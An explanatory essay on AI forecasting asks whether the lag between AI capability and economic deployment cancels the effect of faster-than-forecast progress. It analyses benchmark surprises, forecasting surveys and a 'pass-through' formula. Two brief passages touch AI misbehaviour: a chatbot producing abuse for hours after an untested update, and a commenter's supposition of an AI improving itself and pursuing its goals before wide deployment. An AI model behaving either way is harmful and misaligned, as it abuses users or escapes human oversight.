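# Does the lag between AI capability and its deployment cancel the effect of faster AI progress?

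## What does the argument claim?

Researchers publish forecasts, usually called "AI timelines", of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability or change the world in some large way. Much of the evidence for these forecasts comes from benchmarks, which are standard tests, such as sets of mathematics problems or programming tasks, that developers use to score each new model. In recent years, models have often reached a given score sooner than forecasters predicted. Some people conclude that we should also expect the later events in these timelines sooner, including the economic upheaval that many forecasters expect at the end.

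A common reply is that economies are slow to adopt new technology. Firms have to buy it and reorganize their work around it, staff have to learn it, and regulators sometimes have to approve it. If all that takes decades, AI reaching a given test score two years early may not seem to matter much.

Four terms make the disagreement more precise, and preparing tax returns for small companies can illustrate them. The capability date is when AI systems can do this work reliably and at an affordable price, whether or not any accountant uses them. The impact date is when their use produces a stated effect, such as halving the price of a return. The deployment lag is the time between the two dates. Pass-through is the shift in the impact date divided by the shift in the capability date that caused it. If the capability arrives four years earlier than expected but prices halve only three years earlier,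 pass-through is 75%.

### The argument in steps

1. AI systems have reached benchmark scores earlier than forecasters predicted.
2. They did so because AI capability is growing faster than the forecasters assumed, so the capability dates for harder work will come earlier too.
3. Economic and social effects follow capability after a deployment lag.
4. The lag is about the same length whether the capability arrives early or late.
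5. So the effects, up to and including a transformation of the economy, will also come earlier, by roughly as many years.

The argument allows for a long lag. Suppose forecasters expected a capability in 2040 and its economic effect in 2060, but the capability arrives in 2035. If the lag is still twenty years, the effect comes in 2055, five years early. It would also come five years early if the lag were two years or fifty. A critic who accepts the first three steps therefore has to show that the lag grows when the capability comes early, for instance from twenty years to twenty-five. This is why most of the dispute is about step 4, and why "diffusion takes decades" is a weaker objection on its own than it sounds.

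Few people dispute that the surprises happened, but they were not all of the same kind. *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that AI experts in 2023 did not expect AI to manage simple Python programming until 2025, though it could probably already do so in 2023. Those experts were wrong about what AI could already do, which is a different mistake from misjudging the speed of progress.

The inference from test scores to capability in step 2 is shakier. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for slow impact. It argues that benchmarks measure progress in methods but are weak evidence of usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. Forecasting makes the problem worse because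 forecasting questions need unambiguous answers, so the people who write them tend to ask about narrow skills such as exam performance. When a model reaches a score earlier than forecast, it may mean only that the test was easier for a machine than expected.

Step 4 has critics on both sides. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that faster capability growth increases the economic and social friction that deployment meets, which would lengthen the lag just when capability runs ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor overestimate the barriers to deployment. It reports that a hugely influential website put an untested update of its built-in AI into service, and the chatbot produced abuse for hours. The episode shows that some firms deploy with hardly any delay, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals or courts.

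### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor split the path from laboratory to economy into stages, which the AI code editor can illustrate. Invention is the development of new AI methods, here the large language model, a program that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of it. Innovation is the development of products that people can use, such as an editor in which a programmer describes a change and the model writes the code. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use the product, as when someone who has never programmed makes a simple app with it. Diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption rises, and it may involve new company structures, laws and norms if the technology is disruptive enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the same ideas, Narayanan puts "extreme personalization" at the end of the code editor's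 path, which presumably means that people would have software made for their own needs instead of all buying the same package.

Narayanan matches each stage with a different measure: benchmarks for methods, "uplift" studies (which compare how people perform with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. The argument therefore relies on surprising benchmark results, which measure the first stage, to predict changes in economic indicators, which measure the last.

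The capability date falls somewhere between the two, after invention. A model that writes a correct function four times in five has passed the invention stage, but it can't yet do the job reliably if the programmer can't tell which fifth is wrong and has to check all of it. Product work closes part of that gap, through automatic tests, access to the company's own code, and sensible limits on what the model may change. A forecaster who measures the lag from the benchmark score will therefore find a longer one than a forecaster who measures it from reliability, even for the same code editor in the same economy. Years gained on a benchmark can also be lost before the lag begins, in which case the problem is in step 2.

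The stages also don't happen strictly in sequence. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, reads it as claiming that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous one is in wide use, because systems need experience of real work to improve. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars, where better cars could drive in more realistic conditions, which yielded better data, which made better cars. This loop took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand. Where this holds, deployment affects when a capability arrives, so the lag is more than a fixed delay after the technology is ready. How much other work resembles driving in this way is an open question. Coding probably resembles it less, since developers can run and test code in the lab.

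Narayanan and Kapoor don't use the term "pass-through", but they make two claims about it that are easy to confuse. The first is that transformative effects will take decades. This is compatible with every step of the argument above, since a lag of decades can be constant. The second is that their case holds even if progress in methods speeds up without limit, so the speed of methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". This amounts to a pass-through near zero, which contradicts step 5. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they conclude that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view.

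The newsletter cautions against inferring social effects from technical ones, citing a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, described the years to 2026. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that those about its social effects were not even right in direction. This is only one forecaster's record, and while it is a fair warning about predicting what the effects will be, it is weaker evidence about when they will come.

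### What counts as transformative

The length of the lag depends on the impact in question. In discussions of AI timelines, that is usually the arrival of "transformative AI", which has at least two common definitions. The looser one counts AI as transformative if its effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The stricter one sets a threshold for economic growth. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines uses growth in gross world product of about 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, has also defined "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year.

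*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, argues that AI can also be transformative in a weaker sense, as the internet was, by raising productivity and changing habits, but that many hurdles stand between that and accelerating growth.

In a 2021 online discussion, one participant used a rough calculation to show how high the growth threshold is. In 2020 the average American's teleworking days rose from 2.4 to 5.8 a month. If AI took over all of that work within a single year, productivity would rise by about 29%, just over a threshold of 25%. This estimate is generous because it treats all telework as work that AI could do, when some of it was schooling at home, and because it assumes that the people whose work AI took over would find something equally productive to do. It also covers only one year of such growth, and the next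 year would need another boost of the same size. But it is too low in one respect, because it leaves out jobs that only make sense when labour is very cheap or very fast, which the participant it answered had pointed out.

If AI became able to do all remote office work on a particular day, changes in habits and productivity like those the internet brought might follow within a few years. Economic growth of 25% a year would require much more, probably including robots and factories, and might never come. An effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution has no sharp date, and people may agree only in hindsight that it happened. The lags between the capability and these three impacts differ by decades, and a change in the capability date would not necessarily shift each impact in the same proportion.

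People use the word "timelines" both for when AI will be developed and for when it will change the world. Cotra's model gives the probability that somebody will have developed transformative AI by a given year. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the word means the time until AI has truly transformative effects on the world. Two people who both say "2040" may therefore disagree by the whole length of the lag, and many people now expect very capable AI soon but a changed economy only much later.

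### How the lag entered the timelines debate

Matthew Barnett's 2021 post "Three reasons to expect long AI timelines" is an early statement of the lag argument. He argued first that deployment would lag, because most technologies take decades to get from first development to wide impact. His second reason was that people were overestimating how general current AI methods were, much as researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had expected a solution to chess to unlock other problems. His third was that regulation would slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear power. Barnett concluded that it was hard to see transformative AI arriving within fifty years, and that even on Cotra's more optimistic assumptions these effects would add a few decades.

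An early reply objected that the arguments "prove too much", because they apply equally well to smartphones, reusable rockets or virtual-reality headsets, and nobody would forecast a fifty-year wait for all of those. The same case made about AI forty years earlier would also have implied transformative AI about ten years after the reply. Barnett answered that his claim was relative to current forecasts, which left these considerations out and so should move later. The critic agreed that they should move later, but by something like five years rather than decades. Another commenter had already moved Cotra's estimates about five years later because of deployment lag and regulation, and noted that the estimates already included some allowance for such effects. Both sides therefore agreed that a lag exists, but they differed over its length by a factor of five or more. Neither side asked whether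 the lag would change if AI came early.

Another commenter pointed to a chart showing that newer technologies had spread faster than older ones. Barnett wrote that the chart surprised him, and he changed his mind somewhat.

A commenter who summarized the post noted that deployment lag affects when AI has wide impact, not when someone first develops highly capable AI. The commenter argued that the date of wide impact seems more relevant to practical decisions, because people can still intervene until then. The exception would be an AI that improved itself rapidly and achieved its goals before anyone had deployed it widely. Another commenter doubted that there would be any lag for AI able to do nearly every part of a human job. They compared such a system to a highly skilled immigrant, who finds work within weeks, and said it could found companies without waiting for anyone to adopt it. Others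 objected that most of the valuable uses, such as driving and restaurant work, need physical equipment.

The longest dispute was over regulation. One commenter held that competition would force governments to let AI in, because countries that held back would lose to those that didn't. Another participant replied that this reasoning would rule out overregulation in any industry, yet nuclear power could almost certainly be ten times cheaper than existing sources under appropriate rules. The first commenter denied that such savings were ever possible, citing reactors from the 1970s, whose construction was long since paid off, that produced power at about $29 per megawatt-hour, against $28 for gas and $31 for solar. But those figures come from a regulated industry, so they can't show what nuclear power would cost under light regulation. A commenter made a more useful point about the lag, that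 governments find it much easier to restrain products in public use than programmers writing code inside a company. If so, regulation would delay the impact date but leave the capability date roughly unchanged.

In 2023, two years later, Barnett argued in the same thread that large companies would not make an AI chief executive merely because it acted like one. They would wait for a long record of reliability, as regulators were doing with driverless cars. His correspondent separated two questions: whether an AI could do the job as well as a person, and whether people would believe that it could. The first concerns the capability date and the second is part of the lag, which can therefore last for years after the technology works. Barnett also reported that he had moved from long towards medium timelines, mostly after reflecting on other questions but also because the rate of recent progress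 had surprised him, though he still thought the argument from regulation was underrated.

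## How many years ahead of forecast is AI capability?

The argument depends on how many years ahead of forecast AI capability is, but test scores are measured in percentage points. The simplest way to convert a score into years is to take the score a model has just reached, find the year for which forecasters had predicted it, and count the years in between. If forecasters expected 50% in 2025 and a model scored 50% in 2022, the benchmark surprise is three years.

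### Working out one case

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, paid for forecasts on four AI tests through Hypermind, a platform that rewards forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any system would achieve by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, a set of problems from contests for the best high-school mathematicians. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on AI, estimates that most college-educated adults would solve well under half of the problems. The best model solved about 7% when the test came out in January 2021.

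The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google's Minerva model set a record of 50.3%. A straight line between the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 reaches 50.3% at the end of May 2025, so Minerva was two years and eleven months ahead of forecast.

The surprise was much smaller on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from high school to professional level. Forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44% in 2021 to 57.1% in June 2022, and it rose to 67.5%. If they expected another 13 points over the following year, the score arrived nine or ten months early. On a video-recognition test, the result was just ahead of the forecast. On the fourth test, which measures whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering, the result was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.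 That test arguably comes closest of the four to measuring reliability, which the capability date requires.

The MATH figure depends on when it is measured. Before Minerva the record was still about 7%, so AI was behind the forecast on 29 June 2022. Scores on hard tests often jump, and a lead measured just after a jump will look larger than one measured just before it.

Careless forecasting is a less convincing explanation. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%. Progress on MATH was at least three and a half years ahead of their median forecast.

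The lead then grew, as models made in one year the progress that the 2021 forecasters had expected to take two. Steinhardt said in 2021 that 80% by about 2028 would fit the Hypermind trend. On that rough extension, the June 2023 record of 69.6% would have come in spring 2027, nearly four years later.

By then, though, forecasters had revised their predictions. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compared that year's results with predictions Steinhardt had registered in July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. Metaculus, a website that pools many people's predictions, did about as well. AI was therefore almost four years ahead of the 2021 forecast but roughly on time by the better forecasts of 2022. Whether to shorten a published timeline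 because of MATH depends on when its author last revised it. A timeline from 2024 probably already allows for the surprise, so subtracting those years would count it twice.

### The record on both sides

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a broader check, because its organizers asked about much more than AI. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

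| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (a reading test) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected at least thirty times as much carbon to be captured from the air as actually was. Their error on AI therefore looks more like a mistake about AI than general caution. That error is hard to convert into years, however, because a 9% chance of reaching a score by 2024 is compatible with a median date of 2026 or 2032, depending on how wide a range of dates the forecaster had in mind.

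In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results and noted that the nearer milestones would later show how reliable the experts were. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the predictions and found six too early and six too late, which he called "just right". Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of them about three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

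That would be the largest surprise on record, but Alexander gives a reason to discount it. Over the six years between the two surveys, the predicted dates for the same milestones moved later by a median of three years. He suspects that many respondents have a sense of how many years away a "hard but possible" task should sound, and give roughly that number whenever anyone asks. Such answers will look very accurate in some years and very inaccurate in others, even if the pace of AI hasn't changed much. Three of the nine milestones had already happened before the 2022 survey, so for those the researchers were wrong about what AI could already do.

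Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) found no evidence of bias in either direction in Metaculus forecasts on a set of AI questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers. The article also cites a 2021 analysis that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Questions about MATH and MMLU may be better evidence on the general ability of language models than the average Metaculus question, but people also remember them because the forecasts failed.

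The most useful recent test is a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted AI results on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a comparison of the forecasts with the actual results. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress. The table below gives their median forecasts and converts the errors into time, assuming they expected steady progress during and after 2025.

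| Test | Median forecast | Result | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 9 months |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 4 months |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 | none |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | none |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 5 months behind |

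Epoch AI thinks forecasters got Cybench wrong partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend, and partly because they expected companies to avoid advertising a model's hacking skills. The second reason is a mistake about what companies would report, not about capability. The FrontierMath median also combines forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. In late 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low by around 30%, and those made after it were too high by around 10%.

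In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about time horizons, a measure developed by METR, which tests what AI agents can do (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

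The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, a pace that would have reached 3.1 hours at the start of December. The lead is therefore about seven months, again measured right after a jump. Some of that lead may also come from the delay between a model's completion and its appearance on METR's chart.

AI reached the forecast scores on tests of mathematics and knowledge nine months to four years earlier than the 2021 forecasts predicted, while the better 2022 forecasts for the same tests were roughly on time. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2022 did much worse, predicting dates four to ten years too late for the milestones that ChatGPT reached. Measured against forecasts made since the start of 2025, AI capability has ranged from five months behind to nine months ahead, and has been ahead more often than behind.

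### Test scores and usable work

All of these leads are in test scores, which usually run ahead of usable skill. That gap makes the capability date later, but it doesn't necessarily change how far ahead of forecast that date is. If usable skill always trails the test score by one year, a score that comes two years early means the skill does too. The lead shrinks only if the gap widens as scores rise, or if whatever raised the score doesn't help with the work.

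Some of the distortion comes from the tests themselves. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, close to the expert level of 89.8%, which left later models little room to show improvement. Near such a ceiling, a lead calculated from scores will be too small. In the middle of the range, scores often climb quickly, so the calculated lead can be far too large if the forecaster expected slow early progress to continue.

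Training on test material inflates the lead. The paper that set the MATH record in June 2023 also contained a method that added about ten points, but Steinhardt disqualified it because its developers had trained it on data that the rules excluded. On the forecasters' extended path, those ten points would have added about a year to the apparent lead. Some evaluations are designed to avoid this problem. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tests models on events that happened after their training data ended, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a coding benchmark that scores a run zero if the model consulted a source containing the solution.

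Other rules make AI look less capable than it is. Soon after the June 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code. A commenter on Steinhardt's post objected that this shouldn't count, since the contests that the problems come from forbid calculators. That rule is fair for a test of reasoning, but an engineering firm would let its AI use a calculator. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives another example. Coding benchmarks often reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular repair, and these can reject a different repair that also works.

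Measuring how far AI is ahead of forecast also requires using the same success rate for the forecast and the result. A model that completes hour-long tasks half the time will manage only shorter ones 80% of the time. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, it is two doublings behind, or fourteen months at the pace the expert panel expected. An employer who needs the higher rate has to wait those fourteen months whether the model came early or late, so the wait doesn't change the lead over forecast. But comparing a forecast for 80% with a result for 50% overstates the lead by fourteen months.

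The best direct evidence on the gap comes from software. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems reported by users of open-source programs, and a repair passes if it satisfies a set of automatic tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into such programs, to review 296 repairs by AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which repairs came from AI. They would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that had passed the tests, sometimes for poor style and sometimes because the repair broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

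Maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted, so METR scaled the AI results against that figure. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with automatic tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests but about 8 minutes when graded by maintainers. METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement, which is 2.8 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, work that maintainers would accept arrives about twenty months later than the test score suggests. If they double every four months, it arrives about eleven months later. Both estimates are rough because most of the tasks are short and the 50% horizon requires extrapolation.

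The gap between maintainers' scores and test scores would cancel part of the surprise only if it were growing, and the evidence that it is growing is weak. METR found that scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when maintainers did the scoring than when tests did, but the estimate is uncertain. Among models that held the record on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap narrowed. METR drew no firm conclusion about the trend.

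The gap also doesn't show what the models can't do, because each had one attempt, without the feedback a human programmer would get, and METR thinks better prompting would likely fix many of the faults. Epoch AI's survey contains a hint that usefulness can advance faster than test scores. Forecasters who were nearly right about FrontierMath expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

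### From near milestones to distant ones

Suppose forecasters expected models to reach a certain test score in three years, and models reached it in two. Someone who had predicted transformative AI in thirty years might now move that date earlier by one year, by ten, or not at all. One year is right if the score came from a single jump, such as a new technique found sooner than expected. If progress is running at one and a half times the assumed speed, and continues to, thirty years of progress will take twenty, and the date moves by ten. The date may not move at all if transformative AI depends on something the test doesn't measure, such as skill with physical objects.

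The MATH results show how unstable the second calculation is. In the first year, models made almost four years of expected progress. At that pace, an event forecast to be thirty years away would arrive in seven or eight. The following year they made two years of expected progress, which would put the event fifteen years away. Neither estimate is very reliable, and the difference between them is about twice the lead models had built up on MATH by 2023.

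How far ahead of forecast AI appears also depends on the test. Of the milestones in the 2016 survey, those in language and programming tended to come earlier than forecast, while those in game-playing and robotics came later. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to reach milestones and the order in which it reached them. If transformative AI is defined to include physical work, it requires skills that have lagged, so an early result on a mathematics test is little evidence of when it will arrive.

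Accuracy on short-term questions is also a poor guide to whose long-term forecasts to believe. Respondents to the 2025 survey who expected machines to surpass all workers by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with views about risks by 2100. People with long timelines often accept that scores will rise quickly but doubt that the scores measure what matters, so a high score gives them little reason to change their minds.

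The 2026 panel's forecasts seem to imply different rates of progress. Within weeks, AI nearly reached the level its experts had forecast for the end of the year, but their median date for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations at a comparable cost) was 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They also expected AI to reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success in 2030, although the pace implied by their forecast for 2026 would reach it in autumn 2027. They may expect progress to slow, or they may not have compared the two answers.

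*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends regular forecasting contests on milestones six to twenty-four months away, partly to learn which early results predict later ones. Without that evidence, moving a distant date earlier by as many years as a nearer milestone beat its forecast means guessing why the nearer one came early. Distant dates are already uncertain. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers' median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, while their median date for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply was 2138.

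## How much of an earlier capability date reaches the economy?

Suppose an early test score does mean an early capability, and AI able to do some kind of work will arrive five years sooner than forecasters thought. How much sooner it affects the economy depends on how the lag between capability and deployment changes.

The impact date is the capability date plus the deployment lag, so any change in the impact date is the sum of the changes in the other two. Dividing by the change in the capability date gives the pass-through:

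pass-through = 1 + (change in lag ÷ change in capability date)

A move to an earlier date or a shorter lag counts as a negative change. Suppose the capability date moves from 2040 to 2035, a change of −5 years. Forecasters had expected a ten-year lag, which put the impact in 2050. If the lag grows to thirteen years, the impact comes in 2048, two years earlier than expected, and pass-through is 1 + (3 ÷ −5), or 40%.

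| New lag | Impact date | Years gained | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2043 | 7 | 140% |
| 10 years (no change) | 2045 | 5 | 100% |
| 13 years | 2048 | 2 | 40% |
| 15 years | 2050 | 0 | 0% |
| 17 years | 2052 | −2 | −40% |

To cancel the gain completely, the lag has to grow by a year for every year gained. If a capability arrives five years earlier, a two-year lag would have to become seven years, while a fifty-year lag would have to grow by only a tenth, to fifty-five. Someone who thinks the lag is very long therefore needs only a small proportional change to argue for cancellation, but nobody can estimate a fifty-year lag closely enough to detect a change of that size.

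The last row of the table describes a backlash. If a capability's sudden arrival led a government to ban uses it would otherwise have allowed, the impact could come later than if AI had progressed at the expected pace.

The lag can grow without cancelling the whole gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that regulators, legal frameworks and infrastructure might fall behind when capability accelerates. If this adds one year to the lag for every five years gained in capability, pass-through is still 80%. Leicht adds that friction in deployment also slows AI development, by lengthening the cycle from one model to the next and weakening the incentive to invest. This slowdown should be counted in the capability date. If friction shrinks a five-year gain to four, the formula should start from four, and adding the missing year to the lag as well would count it twice.

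### Can the formula be applied to real forecasts?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* splits the lag into two parts. One runs from the first system with a capability, which probably exists only inside the company that built it, to widespread use in products and workplaces. The other runs from widespread use to measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right if the lag is fifteen years.

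The two parts may also change in opposite directions. Suppose the fifteen years consist of five years to put the systems to use and ten more for the effect on jobs, and the capability arrives in 2027 instead of 2030. If companies put the systems to use a year faster but the effect on jobs takes two years longer, that effect arrives in 2043 instead of 2045. The capability arrives three years earlier and the effect on jobs two years earlier, a pass-through of 67%.

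Surveys that ask about both an early and a late stage seem to offer a direct measure of pass-through. Between Katja Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the second milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that reading, moving the capability date 13 years earlier moved the impact date 48 years earlier. Pass-through would be about 370%, and the lag would have shrunk from 104 years to 69.

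That figure isn't credible. The same calculation for 2016 to 2022 gives −2,600%, because the forecast date for all tasks moved one year earlier while the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. For occupations, Grace also asked when machines could do them all better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers were using them, so the answer is closer to a second capability date than to an impact date. The gap between the two answers probably reflects the wording of the questions more than deployment.

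### When something else arrives last

In these examples, the lag starts when the capability arrives. But some things AI needs may become available on a separate schedule. Suppose that running enough AI to change the economy requires a large expansion of the electricity grid, and that utilities will finish it in 2048 whatever happens in AI research. The impact date is then the later of 2048 and the capability date plus the lag.

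Before the surprise, the capability was due in 2040 and the lag was ten years, so firms would have started using it in 2050, two years after the grid was ready. Now the capability arrives in 2035 and firms are ready to use it by 2045, but they have to wait until 2048 for the electricity. They therefore start using it only two years earlier, although the capability arrives five years earlier.

That is 40%, the same as when the lag grew to thirteen years, but the two cases would differ if the capability moved five years earlier again, to 2030. A lag that keeps growing by three years for every five gained would bring the impact forward by two more years, while the grid constraint would keep it from moving any earlier. A delay in the capability, by contrast, reaches the economy in full. If the capability slips from 2040 to 2045, the impact slips from 2050 to 2055. A forecaster who moves the impact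 date year for year in both directions will therefore be wrong when the capability arrives early.

The unexpectedly early capability date also changes what is worth speeding up. With the capability due in 2035, finishing the grid in 2046 brings the impact forward by two years, whereas it would have made no difference with the capability due in 2040.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the grid's timetable is independent of when the capability arrives. A utility that expects demand earlier can order transformers earlier. If the grid is ready half a year earlier for each year that the capability arrives earlier, it will be ready in mid-2045, and four and a half of the five years will reach the economy.

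Nobody knows these dates in advance, so forecasters can at best estimate the probability that the capability, with its lag, will be the last requirement to be met. For a small shift in the capability date, that probability equals the average pass-through, because an earlier capability brings the impact forward by the same amount if the capability comes last and has no effect otherwise. If the probability is 60%, getting the capability one year earlier brings the impact forward by 0.6 years on average.

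Average pass-through is lower for a larger shift, because the earlier a capability arrives, the less likely it is to be the last thing to arrive. Suppose the grid is equally likely to be ready at any time between 2040 and 2060. The chance that it will be ready is 50% by 2050 and 25% by 2045. If the capability arrives in 2045 instead of 2050, average pass-through is therefore 37.5%, and the expected gain is just under two years. A forecaster who assumed the grid would be ready at the midpoint, 2050, would calculate no gain.

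The probability that every requirement is ready in time falls quickly as requirements are added. If the grid, the liability rules and the trained staff each have an independent 80% chance of being ready in time, all three will be ready in 51% of cases. With ten such requirements, the figure is 11%. Pass-through could therefore be near zero, as Narayanan and Kapoor's position seems to imply, without any change in the lag itself, but only if there are many requirements and their timetables don't respond to AI. If early capability makes utilities, lawmakers and training colleges all hurry, the requirements aren't independent, and multiplying the probabilities gives too low a number.

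### Twice the speed saves less than half the wait

People often describe a surprise as a change of pace, for instance that AI is improving twice as fast as expected. Suppose a capability was twenty years away, and doubling the pace brings it to ten. If deployment still takes another fifteen years, the impact is 25 years away instead of 35. Doubling the pace of progress has shortened the wait for the impact by only 29%.

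| Lag | Wait before | Wait after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 10 years | 50% |
| 5 years | 25 years | 15 years | 40% |
| 15 years | 35 years | 25 years | 29% |
| 30 years | 50 years | 40 years | 20% |

The impact arrives ten years earlier in every row, so pass-through is 100%. Someone who says that a long lag makes faster progress matter less may mean only that ten years is a smaller percentage of fifty than of twenty, which is true but doesn't change the impact date.

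Even if the capability arrived tomorrow, the fifteen-year lag would remain, so faster AI progress could save at most 20 of the 35 years, or 57%.

The calculation assumes that the fifteen years consist entirely of delays that better AI doesn't shorten, such as the length of a clinical trial or a lease. But firms are sometimes waiting for a more reliable or cheaper model. Faster AI progress shortens that wait too, and the wait by definition comes before the capability date.

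The twenty years in this example are close to a real forecast. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* gives a median of twenty years until remote work is fully automated. According to the essay, extrapolating trends in AI's economic impact gives only about a decade, but its author expects those trends to slow. Such trends already include the time that firms took to adopt earlier models, so the twenty years seem to run to an impact date, or something close to one. A reader who added another fifteen years for deployment would be counting much of the same delay twice.

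### What a ten-year horizon hides

Governments and companies often want to know what will happen within a fixed period. Because of the lag, a large change in the forecast may not affect the answer, even when pass-through is 100%.

To see how, assume that a capability has the same chance of arriving every year. If the median wait is 14 years, there is a 50% chance that it will arrive within 14 years and a 75% chance that it will arrive within 28. In general, the chance that it arrives within a given number of years is 1 − 2^(−years ÷ median). For the impact to come within ten years, the capability has to arrive early enough to leave time for the lag, so the chance is

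1 − 2^(−(10 − lag) ÷ median)

Now suppose that surprising results halve the median wait from 14 years to 7.

| Lag | Chance of impact within 10 years | Chance of impact within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% → 63% | 63% → 86% |
| 5 years | 22% → 39% | 52% → 77% |
| 10 years | 0% → 0% | 39% → 63% |

With a ten-year lag, the surprise doesn't change the chance of impact in the next decade, because the capability would already have to exist. An official planning only ten years ahead could reasonably say that faster progress changes nothing. Over twenty years, however, the chance rises from 39% to 63%, the same increase as over ten years with no lag. In every row, the median impact date moves seven years earlier.

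The zeros also depend on knowing the lag exactly. If the lag is equally likely to be five or fifteen years, the average is still ten, but the chance of an impact within ten years is 11% before the surprise and nearly 20% after it. All of that chance comes from the five-year lag, so a planner who uses only the average will miss it.

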